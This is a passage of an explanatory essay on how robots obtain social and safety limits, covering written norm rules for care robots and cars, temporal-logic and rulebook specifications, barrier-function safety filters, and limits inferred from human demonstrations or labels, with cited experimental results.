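or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rear car may accelerate by up to a while it is responding, and then brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

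If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car has to stay about 40 m behind. If b_max is only 6 m/s², 32 m is enough, but if the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65 m. Drivers could hardly drive at all if they had to allow for anything other cars might do, so the model assumes that other cars behave within reasonable bounds. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the guarantee no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

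A car closer than d_min to the car in front must respond within ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b_min. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front if the model's assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats the model as a control envelope and uses it as a case study in formal verification.

The need for a proof also restricts which rules the model can include. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an extra rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. Many drivers would find this sensible, but the rules might then require a car to accelerate and brake at the same time.

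The model shows that engineers can reduce "reasonable" to a few parameters, and that the contested part of the norm is then the values of those parameters. It does not show that politeness can be formalised, because all five rules concern collisions.

### One rule and its exceptions

Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have applied the same idea to care robots by writing *SLEEC rules*, which are meant to capture social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to obtain these rules.

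The rule writers first choose principles, such as privacy and autonomy, from ethics, law and professional codes. They then list what the robot can do and hold guided conversations with users, carers, lawyers and other experts about how each ability might affect each principle. They ask, for example, what a principle protects in this setting and how the robot could put it into practice. Abstract principles need concrete stand-ins, which may include the user's consent for autonomy. The writers use the answers to draft a set of simple rules. The group then looks for cases in which a rule would harm one of the principles, adds an exception for each case, and checks the new version in the same way.

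Townsend and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that helps people get dressed. In the first version of one rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, which respects the user's autonomy. But a neighbour might then see the user naked, so the second version adds "unless the user is undressed", in which case the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. A refusal could upset the user badly, so the third version adds "unless the user is highly distressed", in which case the robot opens the curtains. Townsend and colleagues mention a possible further exception for when it is night and the lights are off.

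Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the third version into logic. Let a mean that the user asks for open curtains, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are to open the curtains (o), to keep them closed (n) and to explain why (s). With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule is

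(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

Exactly one of the three brackets applies to any request, so the robot always has a definite answer. Later exceptions override earlier ones, so their order matters. If the writers had put distress before undress, a user who was both undressed and distressed would be left with closed curtains. Some people might prefer that, but the formula at least shows which choice the writers made.

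### Finding contradictions before the robot does

Rules that seem sensible individually can conflict. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a home-care robot. The developers chose the robot's tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. If the robot finds somebody on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not agree to the call, it must not call for the next few minutes. This can conflict with another rule, which requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

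If someone falls, refuses help, and then the smoke alarm goes off, the rules require the robot both to call for help and not to call. A tool that searches through possible sequences of events finds this conflict, and shortening the ban on calling to one minute resolves it. A second tool finds a worse problem, which is that the robot would never call for unconscious people, who need help most but cannot agree to the call. The repaired rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree.

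In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) tested the second tool on nine systems, including care robots, a self-driving car and a drone that detects tree diseases. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and four technical experts wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool then found 20 conflicts, each arising only in particular situations, and eight redundancies. One redundant rule required a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, although two other rules together already required it within 20. The tool also reported 38 possible gaps, in which the robot could obey every rule and still do something undesirable, though the experts dismissed a few as irrelevant.

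The experts were co-authors of the paper, so the study does not show how well outsiders would use the tool, but it is good evidence that careful people miss contradictions in their own rules. The repairs also made the rule sets longer, since 60 per cent of the repairs added a rule and only 10 per cent removed one.

Software can also enforce such rules while a robot runs. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot in a rehabilitation centre and tested them on 750 randomly generated situations. In every situation, the software chose the action the rules required, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. However, the researchers fed the situations directly to the software, so the robot never had to recognise whether a patient was in pain. Four experts reviewed the rules themselves, but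 all were academics who had published on SLEEC methods, and a patient might have had other objections.

### Rules about time and ranked rules

Some norms concern how long something lasts. A robot may cross a kerb ramp but should not park on it, and a failure set that lists only positions cannot distinguish the two. *Temporal logic* adds operators such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". A designer could write

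□(ramp → ◇[0,5] ¬ramp),

which means that whenever the robot is on a ramp, it must be off it at some point in the next five seconds. The rule addresses the incident in Pittsburgh directly, though somebody still has to choose the five seconds. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives a more domestic example, a robot that must visit the kitchen every hour and every other room every two hours.

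Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous quantities, also measures how well a robot satisfies a rule, as *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) explains. For the rule "always stay at least 1.2 m away", the score is the smallest value of d − 1.2 during the run, where d is the distance to the person in metres. If the robot's closest approach is 0.9 m, the score is −0.3. Reachability analysis computes the same kind of quantity, the smallest future margin, so such a rule fits easily into the existing mathematics.

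Rules can still conflict, and a designer can rank them instead of writing an exception for every clash. *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) has a robot look for an action that satisfies all its social rules and, if there is none, relax them in steps. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a more general system, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that measures how badly a course of action violates it, for example by the time the car spends above a speed limit. The car therefore always has a least bad option, even if every option breaks a rule.

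If an obstacle blocks the lane and the car cannot stop in time, a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above obeying road markings makes the car cross a double white line. If there is an oncoming car, a rulebook that ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions makes the car hit the obstacle instead. Designers can add local rules to an international rulebook, and can leave two rules unranked if they don't mind which one the car breaks.

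Strict ranking is awkward because a robot must avoid even a tiny breach of a higher rule, however badly it breaks a lower one. For example, if keeping 1.2 m from people ranks above keeping kerb ramps clear, the robot will block a ramp indefinitely rather than pass somebody at 1.19 m.

### A safety filter with manners

An ordinary safety filter treats a person and a chair of the same size alike. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that treats people differently from other obstacles. Laser scanners and a depth camera on the robot produce a map of its surroundings, 5 m across and divided into 5 cm squares, and an image-recognition network marks which obstacles are people. A tracker stores people's positions when they leave the camera's view.

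The software then computes a safety function h that is zero at the edge of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. It resembles a rubber sheet that somebody has fastened down around each obstacle and pushed up from below. A standard barrier filter would use the slope of this sheet to limit how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. *Safe-SAGE* replaces the slope with a field of arrows v, and permits a velocity command u only if

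v·u ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant like α in the barrier condition.

At the surface of an obstacle, the arrows point straight away from it, and their length depends on the type of obstacle. In the main comparison, Yang and colleagues used a length of 1.7 for people and 0.5 for objects. Longer arrows make the filter intervene earlier and leave more room. To favour one side for passing, the software draws a loop a short distance outside each obstacle. The arrows along this loop point sideways, steering an approaching robot around it in the chosen direction. Laplace's equation, which also describes how heat settles across a metal plate, blends the arrows smoothly across the remaining space.

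Yang and colleagues tested the filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. In one experiment, a person walked towards the robot, driving it back towards a wall, and stopped with the robot enclosed between them and three walls. When the arrows for people and walls were the same length, the robot stopped almost exactly in the middle of the enclosed space. When the arrows for people were longer, it stopped 0.32 m from the middle, on the side away from the person. A filter with a fixed gap of 1.2 m might have left the robot no permitted position in a small enclosure, but this one still left it somewhere to stand.

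In another measurement, the robot could start up to 0.75 m towards the wrong side of a person and still cross over to pass on the preferred side. Without the sideways arrows, it had to start at least 0.1 m towards the preferred side to pass there. The researchers also ran the filter in a hallway, outdoors and in a crowded cafeteria, and on a humanoid. They do not state how many trials they ran, and they did not ask the people in the cafeteria what they thought of the robot.

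The proof guarantees only that the robot will not enter the space an obstacle occupies. This holds whatever the length of the arrows and whichever passing side the designer prefers, so the proof does not guarantee that the robot will give people extra room or pass on the preferred side, although the filter includes both rules. The proof also assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly and that the map is correct, and it does not fully cover turning because it applies to each heading separately. Even so, *Safe-SAGE* is the clearest evidence here that social rules can run inside a safety filter without weakening its protection against collisions.

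*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a system that uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. A distance of 2 m might count as "medium" to degree 0.7 and as "low" to degree 0.5, so designers can write rules with vague terms such as "adequate distance". The robot interprets its observations in social terms and checks each action against its norms before carrying it out. In casual conversations with a small Nao robot, participants found the version with norms more enjoyable and trusted it more. But the version without norms also never took the initiative, so the norms may not fully explain the difference.

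### Exceptions, perception and numbers

The list of exceptions to a rule has no natural end. A user might want the curtains open because of claustrophobia, or because the window faces an empty field. Townsend and colleagues accept this and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. They would stop adding exceptions when another round no longer increases confidence in the rule. This is sensible, but when the robot meets a case that nobody thought of, it will still apply the rule as written.

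Each exception also gives the robot something new to recognise. The curtain rule needs detectors for undress and severe distress, and the repaired fall rule needs one for unconsciousness. If a user asks for open curtains once a day while undressed, and the detector misses this once in a hundred times, the robot will expose the user three or four times a year even though it follows its rule. The detectors can also create new problems. The robot has to watch the user undress to protect their privacy from the neighbours, and Townsend and colleagues note that detecting distress may create a legal duty to tell the user about it.

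Defenders of written rules reply that people can correct a rule they can see. Their best example is the fall rule. Before anyone had fallen, its writers discovered that it abandoned unconscious people. Calinescu and colleagues add that developers can update such rules without fully retraining the robot. If Starship had published a rule about kerb ramps, a wheelchair user could have pointed out the missing exception before the tests began. This reply seems right about exceptions. It also helps a little with perception, because a written rule makes clear what the robot has to recognise.

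This view is much less convincing for numbers. Software can find the contradiction when a ban clashes with a fire alarm, but it cannot choose between personal distances of 0.8 m and 1.2 m by checking for consistency, because both are equally consistent. Yang and colleagues tuned the lengths of their arrows by hand and leave a more principled method to future work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators, who would need their own evidence about what drivers can reasonably expect. Censi and colleagues suggest learning values such as the minimum clearance from driving data, while the rules against collisions stay at the top of the rulebook, where bad data cannot affect them.

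## The view that limits should be inferred from what people do

Watching people might supply the numbers that written rules leave open. Most people keep their distance from a stranger on an empty platform but couldn't say exactly what that distance is. They also follow norms they would never think to mention. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend making toast in somebody's kitchen. The host would be surprised if the friend broke the plates but would hardly think to ask them not to, and somebody writing rules for a kitchen robot could forget the plates for the same reason.

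If people follow norms that they cannot state, their behaviour is the best record of those norms. It also includes exceptions that nobody has ever listed for them, such as standing closer together in a full lift. Jang and Ghaffari (2024) point out in *Social Zone as a Barrier Function for Socially-Compliant Robot Navigation* that laboratory studies of personal space are less natural, because the participants know they are being watched.

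The main technique for inferring limits from people's behaviour is *inverse constraint learning*. It identifies actions that would have helped a person reach their goal but that they did not take, and treats these as forbidden, whereas plain imitation copies what the person did. The observer has to know the goal in advance, because a detour is only recognisable to someone who knows where the walker is going.

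### A detour round a picnic blanket

Suppose a lawn consists of nine squares in three rows of three, with a picnic blanket on the central square. A walker wants to get from the middle of the west side to the middle of the east side, moving one square at a time but not diagonally. The straight path crosses the blanket and takes two moves, but the walker goes round the north side, which takes four. Nothing physically stops anyone from stepping on a blanket, so if the walker wanted a short path, there must be a rule against stepping on it.

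Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this inference into a puzzle for a computer. Let O(z) be 1 if square z is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The puzzle has two conditions:

ΣO(z) = 0 over the squares of every demonstrated path,

ΣO(z) ≥ 1 over the squares of every shorter path to the same goal.

The first condition implies that the five squares on the walker's path are allowed. The blanket is the only other square on the straight path, so the second condition implies that it is forbidden. The southern detour is no shorter than the northern one, so we can't infer whether its three remaining squares are forbidden. Nine squares allow 512 sets of forbidden squares, and this one walk reduces them to eight.

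Chou and colleagues give the example of a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. The squares can form more than 33 million different sets. After four demonstrations, the first condition alone leaves 256 possible sets, and both conditions together leave three. More demonstrations of the same kind would not narrow these down, because no shorter path passes through just one of the two squares still in doubt.

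A real floor has infinitely many shorter paths, so the software samples them. It changes a known path by a random amount in a random direction and keeps the result if it is shorter than the demonstration and the machine could follow it. A long path might break the rule anywhere along its length, so the software often changes only a short stretch, which leaves fewer squares where the violation could be.

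Even then, the method can identify with certainty only the outer edge of a forbidden region, to a depth of one time step of movement. Any path through the middle also crosses the edge, so a ban on the edge alone would explain why the demonstrator avoided that path. This is harmless for most robots, since they cannot reach the middle without crossing the edge.

People rarely take exactly the shortest path, so when human drivers steered a simulated car round a box and between trees, Chou and colleagues treated an alternative path as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the cost of the driver's path. Their confidence that an alternative was forbidden fell steadily to zero as its cost rose from 90 to 100 per cent. As they had expected, the limits they inferred from these drives had the largest error of any experiment in the paper.

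### Which ban is most likely?

The puzzle leaves eight answers for the lawn and does not rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible bans by how likely each one makes the behaviour that somebody observed. They assume that people usually choose good paths but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a permitted path ξ is

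P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the path's reward, here minus the number of moves, and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted paths. A ban removes paths from Z, which makes the remaining ones more likely.

Among paths that never return to a square, a walker with no bans would take the northern detour about 7 per cent of the time. Banning the blanket raises this to 50 per cent, because only the two detours remain. Banning the middle square of the south side raises it only to about 10 per cent, so the method bans the blanket first.

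The method then looks for a second ban, which can be a mistake. Banning any of the southern squares would raise the probability from 50 to 100 per cent, although the walker may have nothing against the south side and simply had to pick one way round. Without a stopping rule, the method would go on to ban everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry stop when another ban would reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far predicted behaviour differs from observed behaviour, by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. On the lawn, the second ban would reduce it by about 0.69, so the method would still ban the south side after observing a single walker. Observing one more walker who goes round the south would prevent this.

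*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another way to limit the number of bans, a penalty that grows with each one added. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same search, which adds one ban at a time, and extends the approach from grids to continuous movement.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method found the obstacle, though not every square of it, and inferred three bans that did not exist. In a simulated grid, where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, it missed a real ban on diagonal steps up and to the left. Agents going that way would rarely take such a step even if it were allowed, so its absence from their paths was little evidence of a ban.

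### A game between a learner and a classifier

People who cross the lawn on different errands reveal more of it than people who all make the same trip. Kim and colleagues use this in a method that resembles a game. A *learner*, which is a simulated robot, looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current limit allows. A *classifier* then changes the limit to penalise what the learner does and the demonstrator does not. The two take turns, and each solves one of two nested problems:

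Inner: π_k = argmax over π of J(π, r_k), subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ,

Outer: ĉ = argmax over c of (1/K)·Σ_k [J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c)].

There are K tasks. For task k, r_k is the reward, π_k is the learner's policy and π_k^E is the demonstrator's. J(π, f) is the expected total of f when following policy π. A candidate limit c assigns a cost to each state, and ĉ is the current choice of c. The learner may still incur a small cost, δ. In the outer problem, the classifier also uses the learner's policies from earlier rounds.

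On the lawn, the learner starts without any limit and walks straight across the blanket. The walker never did this, so the classifier penalises the blanket. In the next round, the learner has to go around it, and if it happens to choose the south side, the classifier penalises that side too. This is the same mistake as before, but a second task can correct it. If someone else walks along the southern edge to reach a bench, a penalty on those squares applies to a demonstrator as well as the learner, so it does little to help the classifier tell them apart.

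Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalised for doing so, which makes the walls more like norms than barriers. Given demonstrations of only one task, the method inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate limit from each task and merging the results did not work either. Given the data from all ten tasks together, the method approximately recovered the maze. The demonstrations came from computer programs that had been given the walls' locations, so the test does not show how well the method works with demonstrations from people.

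Kim and colleagues show that identifying a limit uniquely would require as many suitably different demonstration policies as there are combinations of state and action. Even the lawn, with nine squares and four moves, would require 36. They consider this unrealistic and instead aim for limits that work well on average for new tasks of a similar kind. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the data needed by choosing the start and goal positions from which a demonstration would be most informative. Researchers can choose these positions for volunteers in a laboratory, but not for passers-by.

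### The inferred limit depends on the body

Qadri and colleagues proved in 2025 that these methods recover the demonstrator's unsafe set rather than the failure set.

Their proof starts from a lemma about the failure set F and the unsafe set B(F), which contains F and every state from which F is unavoidable. The lemma states that a demonstrator who performs a task as well as possible without ever entering F has the same best policies as one who does so without ever entering B(F). Avoiding F requires staying out of B(F), and anyone who stays out of B(F) also avoids F. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour which of the two sets a demonstrator has in mind.

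The rest of the proof concerns the classifier. In the first round the learner has no limits and behaves partly at random, so it visits every state at least occasionally. Suppose the demonstrator also visits every state outside B(F) at least occasionally. Then the states that only the learner visits are those in B(F), and an ideal classifier forbids exactly these states.

The assumption that demonstrators go everywhere they are allowed to go is strong. For example, nobody walks over every square foot of a railway station. Qadri and colleagues concede that a single demonstrator is unlikely to satisfy this assumption in practice, and they rely on a variety of tasks to fill the gaps.

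Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving round a circular obstacle of radius 1 to see what happens when the assumptions hold only roughly. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. Each method of control produced about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. Qadri and colleagues then computed the true unsafe sets by reachability analysis and compared them with the limits inferred by Kim and colleagues' method. The inferred limits resembled the unsafe set of the car that gave the demonstrations. The sluggish car had the larger unsafe set, while the agile car could turn away so quickly that its unsafe set was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier researchers had often used agile systems, which may be why they didn't notice the difference.

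Inferred social distances therefore combine the gap a robot must keep from people with the distance it needs to stop. The robot in the earlier example needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s and must keep a gap of 0.1 m, so at that speed it never comes closer than 0.6 m to anyone. A robot with brakes twice as strong and a required gap of 0.35 m would keep the same 0.6 m distance. An observer who knew only this distance could not tell which robot had to keep the larger gap.

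The mixture matters when engineers move a limit from one robot to another. Suppose the robot with the stronger brakes must keep a gap of 0.1 m, and so stays at least 0.35 m away at 1 m/s. A robot with weaker brakes can treat this inferred limit as its failure set and compute its own unsafe set from it. It then stays at least 0.6 m away, just as it would if it knew the true gap. But if the robot with the stronger brakes is given the 0.6 m limit, it has to start braking 0.25 m earlier than necessary. Limits thus transfer well from agile robots to sluggish ones, but transferring them the other way makes a robot too cautious. Qadri and colleagues expect some excess caution even in the first case unless the demonstrator is extremely agile, but there is none in the braking example.

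This favours limits inferred from pedestrians, because a walking person can stop or sidestep within about a pace, which is probably more than most robots of similar size can do. A limit inferred from forklift drivers would make a small delivery robot needlessly cautious. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several different bodies and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid, which should come close to the failure set itself.

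### Personal space in a shopping centre

Jang and Ghaffari used the public ATC dataset, which contains the paths of people in a 900 m² area of a shopping centre over 92 days. Other well-known datasets cover less than an hour. From the recordings of the central square, they selected moments when a person walking at 0.4 m/s or more had exactly one other person in a 4 m by 5 m space for three seconds. The other person had to be at least 1 m away at first, which probably excluded most couples walking side by side. They also excluded days when an event filled the square. These criteria left 16,181 trajectories.

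For each moment, they recorded the distance and direction from the walker to the other person, and the walker's speed. They discarded 0.2 per cent of the measurements as outliers and drew a boundary around the rest. They then fitted an ellipse, the *minimum social zone*, to the boundary at each speed. They did not need to know anyone's goal, because they looked only at how close people came and not at what people gave up by staying away.

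The zone became the failure set of a barrier function. For a robot with a radius of 0.5 m,

h = d − 0.5 − 0.05,

where d is the approximate distance in metres from the robot's centre to the edge of the ellipse and the last 0.05 m allows for error in that approximation. A planner looked eight steps of a tenth of a second ahead and had to satisfy the barrier condition for the first two.

The robot was tested only in simulation. When a standing person faced it, the robot began to move aside early, because the zone extends further in front of a person than to the side. It slowed to pass somebody in a narrow corridor, and where the path was too tight for two, it waited or made room. Nobody had programmed these behaviours separately. However, the simulated person walked at a constant 0.5 m/s and never reacted to the robot, which knew the person's position and speed exactly. The paper reports no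 ratings by people, so the description of the robot's behaviour as courteous is its authors' own judgement.

A minimum zone also sets a modest standard. Its edge shows how close people came in the closest encounters left after outliers were removed, and most of the shoppers probably kept further apart. Jang and Ghaffari intend it as a limit that a robot must never cross, and they want the robot to start avoiding people well before reaching it. How early it starts depends on the tuning of the barrier function, which the data do not determine.

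### From demonstrations to a safety filter

Engineers can use Qadri and colleagues' result to build a barrier function without knowing the failure set, because inferring the unsafe set also gives them the safe set.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, infer limits from demonstrations to prevent failures that are hard to define formally, such as tailgating. Their method starts with demonstrations, a model of the machine and a controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. In each round, a filter based on the current limit corrects this controller, and a neural network learns to distinguish the resulting states from the demonstrated ones. After several rounds, the network labels new simulated states as safe or unsafe. A second network learns a barrier function from these labels, with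 an extra penalty wherever the function would fall too fast.

The table compares the resulting filters with filters trained on correct labels. A failure means the machine entered the failure set, for instance by hitting an obstacle.

| Simulated task | Failures, inferred labels (%) | Goal reached, inferred labels (%) | Failures, correct labels (%) | Goal reached, correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
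| Point robot avoiding a circle | 0.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor staying off the ground | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

The inferred labels were nearly as good as the correct ones for the pendulum and the car, but the quadrotor hit the ground in about one run in six. A slower version of the training reduced this to 9.3 per cent. The results also depend heavily on the score above which a state counts as unsafe, and Yang and Sibai had to search for a suitable value. In all four tasks, the demonstrators were controllers that used a barrier function, and their behaviour is much more consistent than a crowd's.

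Tests on physical robots have been small. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, had a small robot car learn from records of position alone, without the commands that produced them. This is important for learning from passers-by, whose muscle movements are not recorded. After further training in simulation, the car drove five times through each of four arrangements of obstacles, which were all objects rather than people. The best version reached the goal in 13 of 20 runs and never hit anything, while the same planner without the barrier function collided six times and never reached the goal. Another version with a barrier function also avoided every collision but reached the goal only once.

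*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a system that learns from both safe and "near-dangerous" states. Users demonstrate the near-dangerous states by moving an arm as close to the stationary robot as they would tolerate, or by tilting the cup it holds. These demonstrations partly tell the robot what is wrong. In ten runs of a food-cutting task, the robot never touched the nearby human arm with its knife and completed the task nine times. With two plain imitation methods, it touched the arm in every run.

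Twelve people then worked beside a coffee-serving robot whose barrier function came either from their own demonstrations or from everybody's. One participant found the personal version "exactly how I defined my comfort zone", while another felt that the pooled one aimed the cup at their face. The safety ratings did not show a clear preference for the personal version. With the task policy learned from everybody's data, the two versions averaged 35.4 and 35.3 out of 42, and with individual task policies the pooled barrier function scored slightly higher. None of the differences was statistically significant, but twelve people are too few to rule out a real one.

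### Why people keep away

The walker who goes round the blanket may be respecting the picnickers, following a daily habit or going to look at the roses. Inverse constraint learning treats whatever the assumed goal does not explain as the effect of a limit, so it would forbid the blanket in all these cases. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if the demonstrator departs from the reference controller for a reason other than safety, the states they skip can end up in the forbidden set. In their test with the point robot, the method marked the region far from the obstacle as forbidden only because no demonstration had gone there. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that their method may suppress safe behaviour if the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid ways to do a task.

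Sometimes the demonstrator cannot do better. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes people who control a robot arm through an awkward interface or with a blocked view, so they move it slowly and one direction at a time. A robot that took this for a norm would move the same way even when it could move better.

Scobee and Sastry's experiment with volunteers suggests a partial remedy. They first recorded people crossing the empty floor to learn what people normally do, then added the obstacle and looked for changes. A researcher could similarly record how people cross a lawn with and without a blanket on it, which would account for the roses and the habit. This works for norms about things that are only sometimes present, but it is less useful for a norm that is always in force, since there is no "before" to compare with.

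The opposite error, overlooking a norm that does exist, seems harder to fix. The method can infer a ban only when breaking it would be tempting, as with the missed diagonal step. It can also miss a norm that depends on something the robot's state leaves out. For example, pedestrians often stop on a kerb ramp while they wait for the lights, and step aside when a wheelchair comes. If the robot's state does not include the wheelchair, the method treats each pedestrian who stops as evidence that stopping on a ramp is allowed.

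People also break norms, so what they do is only indirect evidence of what they think one ought to do. Scobee and Sastry require every demonstration to respect a limit, so if a single person cuts across the blanket, their method treats crossing it as permitted. The game between learner and classifier compares averages, so one offender among hundreds should matter less. Jang and Ghaffari remove outliers, but somebody has to choose how many measurements to remove, in this case 0.2 per cent, just as somebody chose the quartile of volunteers whose pain set the industrial pressure limits. None of these methods helps when most people break the norm. If nearly every driver on a road speeds, a car that learned from their driving would infer a speed limit higher than the real one.

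Finally, what people do around each other may not be what they want from a robot. Two walkers who pass closely can exchange a glance or turn their shoulders, and each has a fair idea of what the other will do next. A robot that passed at the same distance without these signals could well alarm people. Recordings of people near robots would avoid this problem, but people step aside for robots, and a robot that learned from this might learn not to give way. Jang and Ghaffari expect that robots may need a larger zone than people do, and believe that only experiments with real robots can determine its size. They plan to ask the participants for feedback and adjust the zone accordingly.

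## The view that limits should come from what people say

Asking people is more direct than watching them. A patient who dislikes having a robot beside the bed can say so, whereas an observer would have to wait until the patient gave something up to avoid the robot. The answer is also about robots rather than about how people treat each other. People can also give reasons, so the walker who went round the picnic blanket could explain that the detour was because of the roses.

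Most people can tell from a picture that something has gone wrong, say which of two runs they preferred, or state a rule such as "be quiet around the bed". Hardly anyone could define a set of states, so supporters of this view have engineers turn people's answers into limits that a filter can enforce. People also don't have to be good at the robot's task to answer, whereas inverse constraint learning depends on demonstrators who pursue their goals efficiently.

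### Labelling what went wrong

Labelling is the easiest way for a person to specify a limit. Nakamura and colleagues wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. Even if the robot knew where every sweet was, an engineer would struggle to write a formula for the failure set, or a model of how a soft bag moves when the arm pulls on it. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

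Their *latent safety filter* learns what an engineer would normally supply by hand. It starts with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes when the robot acts. One part compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. Another part predicts the next latent state, z′, from z and the robot's command u. For the bag of sweets, z contained 98,304 numbers. The recordings covered 1,300 attempts. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled the sweets.

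People then label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network ℓ learns to give safe images positive scores and failed images negative ones. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over the safe images + average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over the failed images,

where δ is a positive constant. If δ is 0.1, a safe image that scores 0.3 adds nothing, one that scores 0.02 adds 0.08, and a failed image that scores 0.3 adds 0.4. Without δ, the network could reach a perfect total by giving every image a score of zero. The latent states with negative scores form the failure set.

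The last step is to compute V, the smallest future margin, with the usual reachability recursion, using ℓ as the margin and z′ as the next state. No grid could cover 98,304 dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. All the trials take place inside the world model, so the robot does not spill more sweets while it learns. In the simulated driving test, each run in the world model started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from anything in the recordings. The finished filter is a switching filter that uses the world model to predict the next state.

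### How well the learned limits worked

A conventional solver can compute the true unsafe set for a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, which allowed an exact check of the filter. Working from images, the filter classified states with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.987 for a version that knew the car's exact position. The image-based filter mistook about 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states for safe ones and 2.7 per cent of the safe states for unsafe ones. The simulator produced the labels from the car's true position, so the score is good evidence of how the method performs with perfect labels but not of how it would perform with labels from people.

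In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one run, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while ℓ turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. The labels covered only fallen blocks, so the filter had learned without direct labels when a fall was inevitable.

Nakamura and colleagues used the same task to test soft penalties, which defenders of purely physical limits recommend for social norms. A controller trained with a penalty for toppling blocks still toppled at least one in 18 of 50 runs (36 per cent). With the filter added, this fell to 20 per cent, and the arm lifted the green block without an accident in 80 per cent of runs, up from 64 per cent. A rival filter that blocks commands above a chosen level of risk cut accidents to 22 per cent, but only at a setting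 that left 70 per cent of runs unfinished. Nakamura and colleagues concede that more tuning might have improved the penalty. The 20 per cent accident rate with their filter is also much higher than "verified" usually implies.

For the test with real sweets, they trained a controller on deliberately bad demonstrations, in which people lifted a sealed bag by its closed end. When the bag was open, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 runs, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A well-trained controller lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make it spill more.

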